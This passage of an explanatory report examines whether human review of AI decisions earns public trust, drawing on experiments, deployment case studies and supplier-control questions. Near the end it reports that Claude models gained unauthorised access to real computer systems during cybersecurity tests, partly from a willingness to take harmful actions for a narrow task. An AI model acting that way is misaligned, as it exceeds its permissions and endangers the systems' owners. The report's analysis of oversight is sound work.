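Patients and welfare claimants depend on a doctor or an official, whom they may never meet, to correct the system. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, tested how much this human involvement matters to people compared with other things they want.

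In December 2019, researchers asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between pairs of imaginary systems for processing visas or parking permits. Every system combined an official with an algorithm. They randomly varied the official's share of the decision, the algorithm's accuracy, the cost, the possibility of appeal and other features to estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a system. The parking permits left officials little discretion for some respondents and a lot for others.

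| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's share rises from none to 75% | +4 points | +3 | +1 |
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Details of the algorithm are unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Cost rises from the lowest to the highest level | −20 | −18 | −18 |

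People preferred a larger human role in visa decisions, but they cared more about being able to appeal, and far more about accuracy and cost. For parking permits, the effect of human involvement was weak enough that it might be due to chance. When officials had a lot of discretion, respondents seemed to like a 25% human share best, perhaps because the discretion made them trust officials less.

Horvath and colleagues had also expected a larger human role to make people more forgiving of a system's other faults, but they found little sign of this. Respondents minded inaccuracy and the lack of an appeal about as much when officials made most of the decision as when officials made none of it.

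These respondents could see each system's accuracy. BetterTogether's patients have no such figure, so they may take the doctor's signature as a sign that the plan is right. A human reviewer could therefore matter more to people's trust in real life than in this experiment, even though the signature may be poor evidence that the plan is right.

The public often hears only that a human is involved. Naomi Aoki studied this assurance in an online experiment, which the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news* lists under a title stressing the importance for public trust of assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop". A welfare office can give that assurance whether its officials spend an hour or ten seconds on each case.

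According to the In-Mind article, people may take the assurance to mean that a human will prevent bad outcomes, consider their circumstances and be open to persuasion. Patients may assume that the doctor can explain DocBot's diagnosis and that someone will take responsibility if it is wrong. Even a human with a purely symbolic role can make a system feel more familiar, just as a picture of a bank card does for paying by phone.

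Some of these expectations have little to do with accuracy. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) found in *Capable but Amoral?* that people considered human experts less capable than an equivalent AI system but more morally trustworthy. Someone could therefore want a doctor involved in her care without thinking the doctor is better than DocBot at choosing the treatment.

### When people learn that review is a formality

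*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) provides some evidence on what happens to trust when the public discovers that the human reviewer does very little. Its broader aim was to find out whether governments that adopt AI successfully might lose support later, as people become aware of what they have handed over.

They analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three short descriptions of government at work, one about tax returns, one about welfare applications and one about bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant can go free before trial. For each subject, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions. The first described people doing the work, with delays, mistakes or inconsistent decisions. The second described AI doing much of it faster and more consistently. The other three repeated the benefits of AI and added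 a problem:

- the government had become dependent on the AI and had lost the expertise to manage without it;
- people could not effectively challenge the AI's decisions;
- nobody could find out how the AI reached its decisions.

After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense that citizens were losing control over decisions, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
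|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, without effective challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with hidden reasoning | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point, but people also felt they had less control. Adding any of the three problems to the description pushed trust below its level when people did the work, even with all the benefits still included. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a problem wanted the government to use less AI.

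The version about challenging decisions is the most relevant to human review. In its tax and welfare descriptions, an official still had to approve every decision, but staff cuts had left too few people to check them. The tax description called the human "a mere rubber stamp". Trust among people who read it was about 0.6 points lower than among those who read about human tax officials. For welfare, the difference was only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. But in both fields, trust was roughly 0.9 to 1.0 points lower than among people who read only about AI's benefits.

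This suggests that a human signature does little to protect trust once people know that the signer doesn't read what they sign. The result can't show how much of the loss of trust was due to the empty signature, because in the same descriptions AI also handled the first stage of appeals, and further challenges were slow and difficult. The wording was also loaded. The tax version ended by describing a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which would probably lower trust even in a government that used no AI.

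The gain in trust from AI's benefits also needs caution. One of the two trust questions was whether the government could be relied on for "quick and good decisions", and people who read the tax and welfare descriptions of AI had just been told that it made decisions faster. They may have been responding to the speed, regardless of whether it came from AI. No version described AI alongside a reviewer who had enough time and did the job well, so the experiment can't measure what effective review would add.

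The participants were all reacting to imaginary scenarios. Reading about a tax office for half a minute is very different from receiving a wrongful demand for money, as thousands of families did in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The experiment also recorded people's views immediately after they read each description, so it can't show whether trust would recover if the government hired more reviewers, or how long the benefits of AI would sustain trust if no problem came to light.

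### Reassurance and blame

These results support an objection to relying on human review to build trust. If people trust a system because a human is present, but the reviewer prevents few errors, the institution has gained trust it does not deserve.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't perform the required oversight well. He also argued that the policies give governments a false sense of security about faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency that might have hesitated to adopt a tool goes ahead because an official will approve each decision.

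This reassurance can be dangerous. Suppose 60% of patients would follow an unsigned DocBot plan, 80% would follow one signed by a doctor, and the doctors who sign the plans change nothing in them. More patients would then follow the signed plans, even though those plans are no safer.

| Wrong plans per 1,000 | Patients following a wrong plan, without signature | With signature |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 40 |
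| 200 | 120 | 160 |

If DocBot is better than the patients' alternatives, the signature does some good, because it also leads more of them to follow correct plans. With 50 wrong plans, 19 more patients get the correct treatment for each additional patient who gets the wrong one. With 200 wrong plans, the ratio drops to 4 to 1, but the signature is just as persuasive. Patients who rely on it have no reason to become more careful when DocBot gets worse, so their trust is poorly calibrated even when it helps them.

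The reviewer may also be less independent than the signature implies. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgments of defendants in simulated cases. A patient who hears that DocBot and a doctor agree may think they reached the same conclusion separately, even if the doctor mostly followed DocBot.

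Green also argues that human oversight lets agencies and the companies that supply them avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. Suppose DocBot proposes a dangerous dose and a doctor who has two minutes to review each plan approves it. The supplier can say that its product only makes suggestions, and the hospital can say that a qualified doctor approved this one. If the hospital disciplines the doctor but leaves DocBot unchanged, it appears to have dealt with the problem while the cause remains. The next doctor is likely to make the same mistake, because reviewers with little time often miss errors.

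This affects both patients' and doctors' trust. Patients may believe that one careless doctor was at fault and keep trusting a system that is no safer. Doctors who see a colleague punished for missing an error she had little chance of catching may start rejecting good plans to protect themselves, or refuse to work with DocBot.

Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and approve the case. Laux's first principle is similar. Under either proposal, BetterTogether could not advertise its doctors' review until it had measured what the review achieves.

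### What a human can offer besides accuracy

A reviewer who doesn't reduce errors can still serve other purposes, which the objection ignores. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, criticises lawmakers who add a human to fix an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. But it also identifies many jobs the human might have besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons for decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, or being someone whom others can hold to account. The In-Mind article likewise criticises the AI Act for focusing on reducing risk and overlooking these other roles.

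If people trust BetterTogether because a doctor will explain a plan and reconsider it when they object, their trust can be deserved even if her review leaves DocBot's error rate unchanged. But this holds only if she can do both, and explaining a plan requires different things than reconsidering it.

People respond to reasons. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) had 4,250 people in Germany read about decisions on a refugee's request to move, a nursery place and admission to university. Some read that a human had decided, and others that the decision was automated. The explanations also varied: some participants received none, some learned only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and some read the general criteria. Others also learned how the criteria applied to the case, or what would have had to be different for the outcome to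 change.

Overall, people thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones. Explanations tailored to the case made both seem fairer, but they helped automated decisions more and in some cases nearly closed the gap. Some of the reassurance people get from a human might therefore come from a good explanation of the decision.

However, the researchers wrote these explanations themselves rather than using the output of a real AI system. They measured whether the explanations made decisions seem fairer, and a fluent but false explanation might do that too. If a doctor only repeats DocBot's reasoning trace, she may lend her authority to an account that doesn't reflect how DocBot reached its answer. She can avoid this by giving her own medical reasons for the treatment. She can do that without knowing how DocBot arrived at the plan, but she needs to examine the patient and think about the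 plan first, which takes more than two minutes.

The doctor's ability to explain a recommendation may also depend on other people. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight comes from professionals' relationships with one another, with developers and with the people affected. Banks warns that AI's seemingly certain answers may discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice. A doctor who can't explain an odd recommendation should be able to ask a specialist or someone at the company that built DocBot.

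Whoever hears an appeal must have the authority to change the decision and must look at the case afresh. One advantage of an appeal over routine review is that the person appealing can supply facts the AI never had. A patient might explain that she stopped taking a drug listed in her records. Sele and Chugunova's participants were given no such facts, which may be one reason their changes did more harm than good.

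Appeals can also make better use of scarce time. Reviewing 1,000 plans for two minutes each takes about 33 hours. In that time, a doctor could spend 40 minutes on each of 50 appeals. Horvath's respondents might well prefer appeals, since removing the option to appeal put them off more than removing human involvement in the original decision.

But an appeal corrects only mistakes that someone notices and can contest. A borrower knows when a bank has refused her a loan, but a patient may not know that her dose is too high. Even if she suspects it, she may be unable to object if she is very ill or doesn't speak the language. BetterTogether would still need another way to find these errors, such as checking a random sample of plans.

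A doctor can fairly take the blame for a bad plan only if she had the time, information and authority to stop it. If she didn't, the hospital has to accept responsibility, for example by promising to compensate injured patients regardless of who signed the plan. This promise also gives managers a financial reason to fix DocBot. The hospital can make it without having a reviewer for every decision, so responsibility is a weaker argument for routine review than it seems.

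Even if BetterTogether provides all of this, patients could still trust it for the wrong reason. A patient might believe that her doctor has checked DocBot's calculations when the doctor's role is to explain the plan and hear objections. The hospital could check for this misunderstanding by asking patients what they think the signature means and comparing their answers with what doctors do. It could then tell patients plainly, for instance, that a doctor will discuss any plan and can change it, but does not recheck every dose.

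Hospitals have some reason to fear that admitting the limits of a doctor's review would reduce patients' trust, since respondents in Wuttke and colleagues' study lost trust when they read about weak safeguards. But the descriptions they read offered no working alternative. A fairer experiment would tell patients about both the limits of the review and an effective right of appeal.

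## Which real deployments kept trust over time, and which lost it?

Experiments on public trust last minutes, and the people in them have little to lose. Records of deployed systems cover years and sometimes include a failure that people noticed, but they are harder to interpret because many things change at once. This section compares five cases by how predictable the system was, what its users could understand, who could correct it and how fast, what happened to trust, and what else could explain the outcome. Only two of the cases include research interviews with users about their trust. In the other three, the main evidence is what people did, such as abandoning a device or suspending a permit.

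### An aircraft that avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when a crash is imminent, levels the wings, pulls up hard and hands control back to the pilot. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that it had saved four by September 2016.

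Distrust was one reason development had taken decades. Refusing to depend on a sound system can also kill people. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, discusses the delay alongside the crash of a Black Hawk helicopter in fog at night. The disoriented crew had set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late, and 11 people died.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the engineers tried to win pilots over. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which were often false alarms and could not help an unconscious pilot. For Auto-GCAS, the engineers ranked three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions.

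To apply the second principle, the engineers had to know when a takeover would annoy a pilot. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit and rated how anxious they had been. The results gave the engineers what they called a nuisance budget, the time between the point where a pilot would no longer object to a takeover and the last point where the aircraft could still clear the ground. If the budget in a certain dive is 1.5 seconds, the system can take over at any point in that time without bothering an alert pilot, and still pull up in time if the pilot is unconscious.

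Lyons and colleagues then interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work in tests, and it used a manoeuvre they had learned in training. Pilots could see a takeover coming because two arrows on their display move towards each other as it approaches. None of this required them to understand the algorithm.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots in ordinary service, a more typical group than test pilots. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, though they kept some healthy scepticism. In 2019 the Air Force began to fit Auto-GCAS to a second fighter, the F-35, which suggests that the institution's trust in the system had lasted.

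Pilots can override Auto-GCAS or switch it off, which may have made it easier to accept. But in the emergencies it was built for, the system corrects the pilot, and no one has time to review its decision. Testing before the flight justified relying on it in those moments.

Other features of the case could also explain the trust. The task is narrow, and the physics governing it doesn't change. The pilots had a strong reason to want the system to work because their own lives were at stake. Niedober (2014) credits the close match between the cultures of the engineers and the test pilots. The Air Force also paid for the original case study, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, so the research was not independent.

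Too much trust is also a danger. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes the system will always save him may fly more aggressively and use the arrows to judge how low he can go.

### Two warning systems for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases. One of the most common tools comes from Epic Systems, which also supplies the electronic records. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

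Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, much worse than the company had reported. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

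Epic disputed the findings, and one of the researchers accepts in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company's analysis was not wrong in its own terms. Epic had defined sepsis by hospital billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs. A hospital that read only Epic's figures would have learned how well the tool predicted those codes, but its doctors wanted to know how well it predicted sepsis as they would diagnose it.

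The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses these orders can score well without alerting doctors to anything new.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version replaced billing codes with a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital could also tune it to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

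False alarms remain a problem. When the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied by site. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

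Despite the 2021 study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, by Epic's own count. Another 95, with 731 hospitals between them, used the second. Some of those on the old version may have tested it locally and been satisfied, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them. Keeping a tool that comes with the records system is also easier than replacing it. Epic's model is a poor example of lost trust, because institutions kept relying on it after researchers had shown that this reliance was badly justified.

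Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When it raises an alert, a doctor or nurse records in the patient's chart whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. With most such systems, staff respond to 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital assigns people to respond to them.

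For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood how TREWS worked, and some wrongly thought it checked whether readings had passed fixed limits. The clinicians did not think knowing why it produced a particular result would change their decisions, and they rarely had time to look at the screen showing which factors had counted most.

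They trusted it because they had watched it work on different kinds of patients, colleagues or department heads had recommended it, and they knew of studies testing it. They could also question the developers and ask for changes. One doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his own, a question the Epic studies show is worth asking.

Among other changes, staff had TREWS alerts delayed until a patient showed signs of organ damage that a doctor could check at the bedside. This shortened the warning time but let staff verify the alerts. Staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This figure is not comparable with Epic's 13% to 26%, because it depends on the judgment of staff who had just seen the alert.

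The best evidence that this trust was deserved comes from a 2022 study of the same five hospitals by Adams and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Patients were not randomly assigned to fast or slow responses, though, and a ward with enough staff to answer alerts quickly probably does other things quickly too.

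TREWS also benefited from comparison with the hospital's previous alert, which had kept telling doctors to repeat a blood test on patients they had already ruled out. One doctor called that alert "irritating". Suchi Saria, the senior researcher on both studies, founded the company that sells TREWS, but the system still has a good reputation among outside researchers. Wong, Currey and colleagues name it among the systems with better published results than Epic's new version.

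### An AI stethoscope in general practice

The TRICORDER trial in the UK tested a stethoscope that records a patient's heart for 15 seconds and sends the recording to AI software that checks for heart failure, an irregular rhythm and valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, published in *The Lancet*. They randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive the device and 109 to carry on as usual. Together the practices had more than 1.5 million patients.

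After a year, the practices with the device had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). But patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices.

The team presented the second figure first, at a conference in August 2025, and newspapers reported that the stethoscope doubled detection. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), a blog post by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains why this figure is weaker evidence. Randomisation made the two groups of practices comparable, but doctors then decided which patients to examine with the device. The researchers also lacked the data to include about half of those patients. A reader's comment on the post adds that patients examined with the device were older and more likely to have high blood pressure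 and kidney disease.

A rough calculation suggests that much of the doubling came from which patients doctors chose to examine. Doctors made 12,725 examinations with the device, covering at most 1.8% of the patients at their practices. If the examined patients had an average risk of heart failure and the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, the practices' total would rise by about 2.4%, close to the top of the trial's interval. But doctors mainly used the device on people with symptoms such as breathlessness. If these patients had five times the average risk, the total would rise by about 12%, which is outside the interval.

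Use of the device also fell. The British Heart Foundation, which helped fund the trial, reports in *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* that 70% of the practices that received the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently by the end of the year. The 972 users averaged about 13 examinations each.

The researchers blame how the device fitted into the working day. Kelshiker says in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that it added steps to routine care and didn't connect well with patients' electronic records. Under the trial's protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), each doctor had to install an app on their own phone, log in, pair the phone with the stethoscope and have a good enough connection to reach the software. Each practice received one training session. In Medicine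 Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation also points to infrequent use and cautions that the technology did not necessarily fail.

Distrust could also have played a part. Two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, and each needed a blood test or heart scan to find out. A doctor who has sent several healthy patients for tests might well stop using the device. The published accounts don't mention measuring doctors' trust, so they can't rule this out.

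The workflow explanation has more evidence, since it comes from the doctors themselves, but it is hard to separate from the effect of false alarms. Doctors tolerate awkward equipment when they think its results are useful, and a false alarm is more annoying when it took effort to produce. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving some practices a version that writes results directly into the patient's record. If doctors there kept using it despite the same rate of false alarms, workflow was the main problem. The protocol listed a connection to the records as one possible remedy if early use was poor.

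Most of the practices stopped using the device, but interest in it has continued. When the British Heart Foundation described the results, the researchers were planning to introduce it in Wales, south London and Sussex.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare, which the tax authority pays in advance and can demand back if the claim was wrong. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk that they were incorrect or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores without any information about why the model had scored them so highly.

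This arrangement had a human in the loop who could clear a family. But an official who knows only that a computer rated a family as risky can't check why. She can only look for mistakes, and a complicated claim often contains one, such as a missing signature or a small contribution the parents failed to pay. The authority could demand the whole year's allowance back over such a mistake, so some families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros.

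If the official had seen the reasons for the score, she might have objected to the use of nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. The missing explanation mattered more here than it did to the staff who used TREWS, because a nurse who receives an unexplained alert can check the patient, whereas the official was reviewing a file that the score had already made look suspicious.

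Correction was also extremely slow, and for years hardly any of the officials, managers and judges who could have put things right did so. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only years later. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the rule that let the authority reclaim everything.

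A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each and was still processing their claims in 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this was the model's fault. Many families instead came under suspicion when fraud investigators suspected a whole childminding agency and stopped payments to all its customers. The rule about reclaiming the full allowance would have ruined families no matter how they were selected. Public trust in the Dutch government fell in 2021, but the country was also going through pandemic lockdowns and a long failure to form a new government. Human review did not protect families or the institution's reputation, and we can't tell from this affair whether a better algorithm would have.

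### Cruise after the San Francisco crash

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

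Nobody could have corrected the car in time. Its movement lasted about four seconds, if it sped up and slowed down evenly. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who monitored accidents, and one later recalled that the car was already pulling over when he saw it. The company also had a good record, since this was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian.

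A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, describes what happened next. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the first impact, and the company's leaders became preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused it. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's staff met several government bodies that day and planned to show them a full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions, without mentioning the dragging themselves.

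In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. City transport, police and fire officials saw it clearly, replayed it several times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff said it had.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's permits, states in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage it initially saw ended at the first stop and that Cruise disclosed no further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended the permits immediately, with no set end date (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

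The DMV gave two legal grounds for its order: the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian is involved in a crash, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV did not say whether either ground alone would have led it to act, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if its staff had described the dragging at the first meeting.

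Investigators disagree about Cruise's motives. Quinn Emanuel, hired by Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no evidence that anyone had set out to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted giving the federal road safety agency a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and a later report did not correct the omission, although the company had sent the agency the full video. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and to report on its compliance each year for three years.

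Cruise fixed its software much faster than it could repair its reputation. By early November 2023, it had recalled 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car still after the crash. Regulators also needed assurance that Cruise would tell them about the next fault, which a software update could not provide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need, so the crash was not the only reason it ended.

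### What the comparison allows

| System | Predictability | What users could understand | Who could correct it, and how fast | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS | High: one manoeuvre, few false alarms | When it was about to act | Pilots could override it or switch it off, but not if unconscious | Pilots kept using it; the Air Force extended it |
| Epic sepsis model | Varied between hospitals; many false alarms | Little of the first version's weakness until outsiders tested it | Staff could ignore alerts; a new version took four years | Many hospitals kept even the weaker version |
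| TREWS | Alerts came with signs that staff could check | Its behaviour, but not its calculations | Staff, usually within three hours | Staff kept responding |
| AI stethoscope | Two-thirds of heart failure flags were false | A flag for each condition | Doctors, with a blood test or scan | Most practices stopped or rarely used it |
| Dutch risk model | Hidden from officials and families | A high score without reasons | Officials, managers and courts, over years | The government resigned |
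| Cruise | Failed in a rare kind of crash | Regulators relied partly on the company's account | Nobody during the crash; the DMV after 22 days | Cruise lost its permits |

Both systems that kept their users' trust act later than they could. Auto-GCAS waits until a pilot would no longer object, and TREWS waited for signs that a doctor could see. Their designers accepted a smaller margin of safety in return for fewer false alarms, and users seem to have valued that tradeoff. BetterTogether could make the same choice by letting DocBot interrupt doctors only about problems they could confirm at the bedside, but it would have to count the patients harmed by the delay.

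TREWS also fit the work better than the stethoscope did, because it sat inside the patient's record while the stethoscope needed a phone and an app. Outside validation was less clearly linked to trust. It exposed the weakness of Epic's first model, and the second version was better, but many hospitals ignored the warning about the first. Doctors stopped using the stethoscope even though its software had done well in outside tests and had regulatory approval. Outside testing showed whether institutions should depend on a system, but it did little by itself to make them start or stop.

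The Dutch authority and Cruise both withheld information and lost trust, but none of the five cases includes an institution that was open about a serious failure and kept its permit or public support. It is reasonable to think that openness would have helped, since both scandals grew when outsiders discovered what had been withheld, but these cases don't establish that it would have been enough to preserve trust.

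The cases also differ in whose trust was involved. Pilots and nurses decided whether to depend on a tool that helped them do their own jobs, but Dutch parents and San Francisco's pedestrians had no say and were the ones harmed. Trust may last when the people who use a system are also the ones it protects, or at least see its benefits themselves. That explanation fits the table about as well as false alarms or candour do, and it is impossible to tell which is right from so few cases, all chosen because their outcomes were already known. None of the systems was a language model. Each produced a score, a flag or a movement, which is far easier to test than a treatment plan in prose.

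Of the five deployments, only TRICORDER assigned the system at random, and the impressive results among willing users disappeared in the overall comparison. Nobody has tested TREWS or Auto-GCAS this way. The TREWS death rates come from the same kind of comparison that made doctors with the stethoscope look twice as good as doctors without it.

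## Who validates and corrects a model that the institution did not build?

Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model could adjust the alert threshold, but only Epic could change how the model calculated its scores. An institution that uses a general-purpose language model depends on its supplier in the same way. A language model also does far more than produce a score, so there is much more behaviour that the institution can't change.

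### Who controls what

Suppose DocBot runs on a general-purpose model. The developer chooses the model's training data, decides how it should behave, adds safeguards such as filters that block certain requests, and decides when to release a new version. BetterTogether writes the instructions that the model receives with each case (the prompt), decides which records DocBot may read and which actions it may take, and negotiates the contract. The hospital normally sees only what the model writes and does, and can't inspect its training.

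Each party can therefore make different corrections. The times below are rough estimates.

| Correction | Who can make it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reject or change one output | Institution | Seconds or minutes |
| Withdraw a permission | Institution | Minutes |
| Rewrite the prompt and test the result | Institution | Hours or days |
| Change the developer's filters | Developer | Hours to weeks |
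| Retrain the model | Developer | Weeks or months |
| Move to another supplier's model | Institution | Months |

Suppose DocBot starts proposing doses that are too high for infants. A doctor can reject each bad dose, and the hospital can, that same morning, block DocBot from sending prescriptions for infants. The hospital's software enforces this block, so it works whatever the model does. Adding "check the weight of every infant" to the prompt is less dependable, because the model may not always follow it. Only the developer can remove the underlying fault, and it has to consider its other customers, since a change that helps one hospital may make the model worse for someone else.

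The hospital knows which patients received the wrong dose, but only the developer, which doesn't see the patients, can retrain the model. A contract between them can set a deadline for responding to reported faults, require notice of updates and let the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one. Keeping the old version protects the hospital from unannounced changes but delays any repairs in the new version.

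Even a developer that acts quickly may need weeks to make corrections. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes the company made in the intervening month. It attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A company can fix a faulty test environment much faster than it can confirm that a model no longer has this tendency.

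### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted more control over Claude than Anthropic would give it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, based on a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

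In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump and Hegseth then accused the company of endangering national security and called it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made that designation formal on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

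Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, objected that Anthropic had trained its own policy preferences into the model. If Anthropic had signed the new contract terms, its lawyers could no longer have objected to a lawful use, but Claude might still have declined some tasks because of its training.

Anthropic did not deny that it trains restrictions into Claude. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the training teaches the model general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The company sued in March, calling the designation an "unlawful campaign of retaliation" for its refusal to allow unrestricted military use.

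News organisations reported that the military kept using Claude after the designation. The removal order allowed this because it gave staff until 2 September to comply. The continued use suggests that the department considered a sudden withdrawal worse than several more months of the risk it had identified. It is weak evidence of how serious that risk was, because an armed force might also need months to replace a system it thought dangerous.

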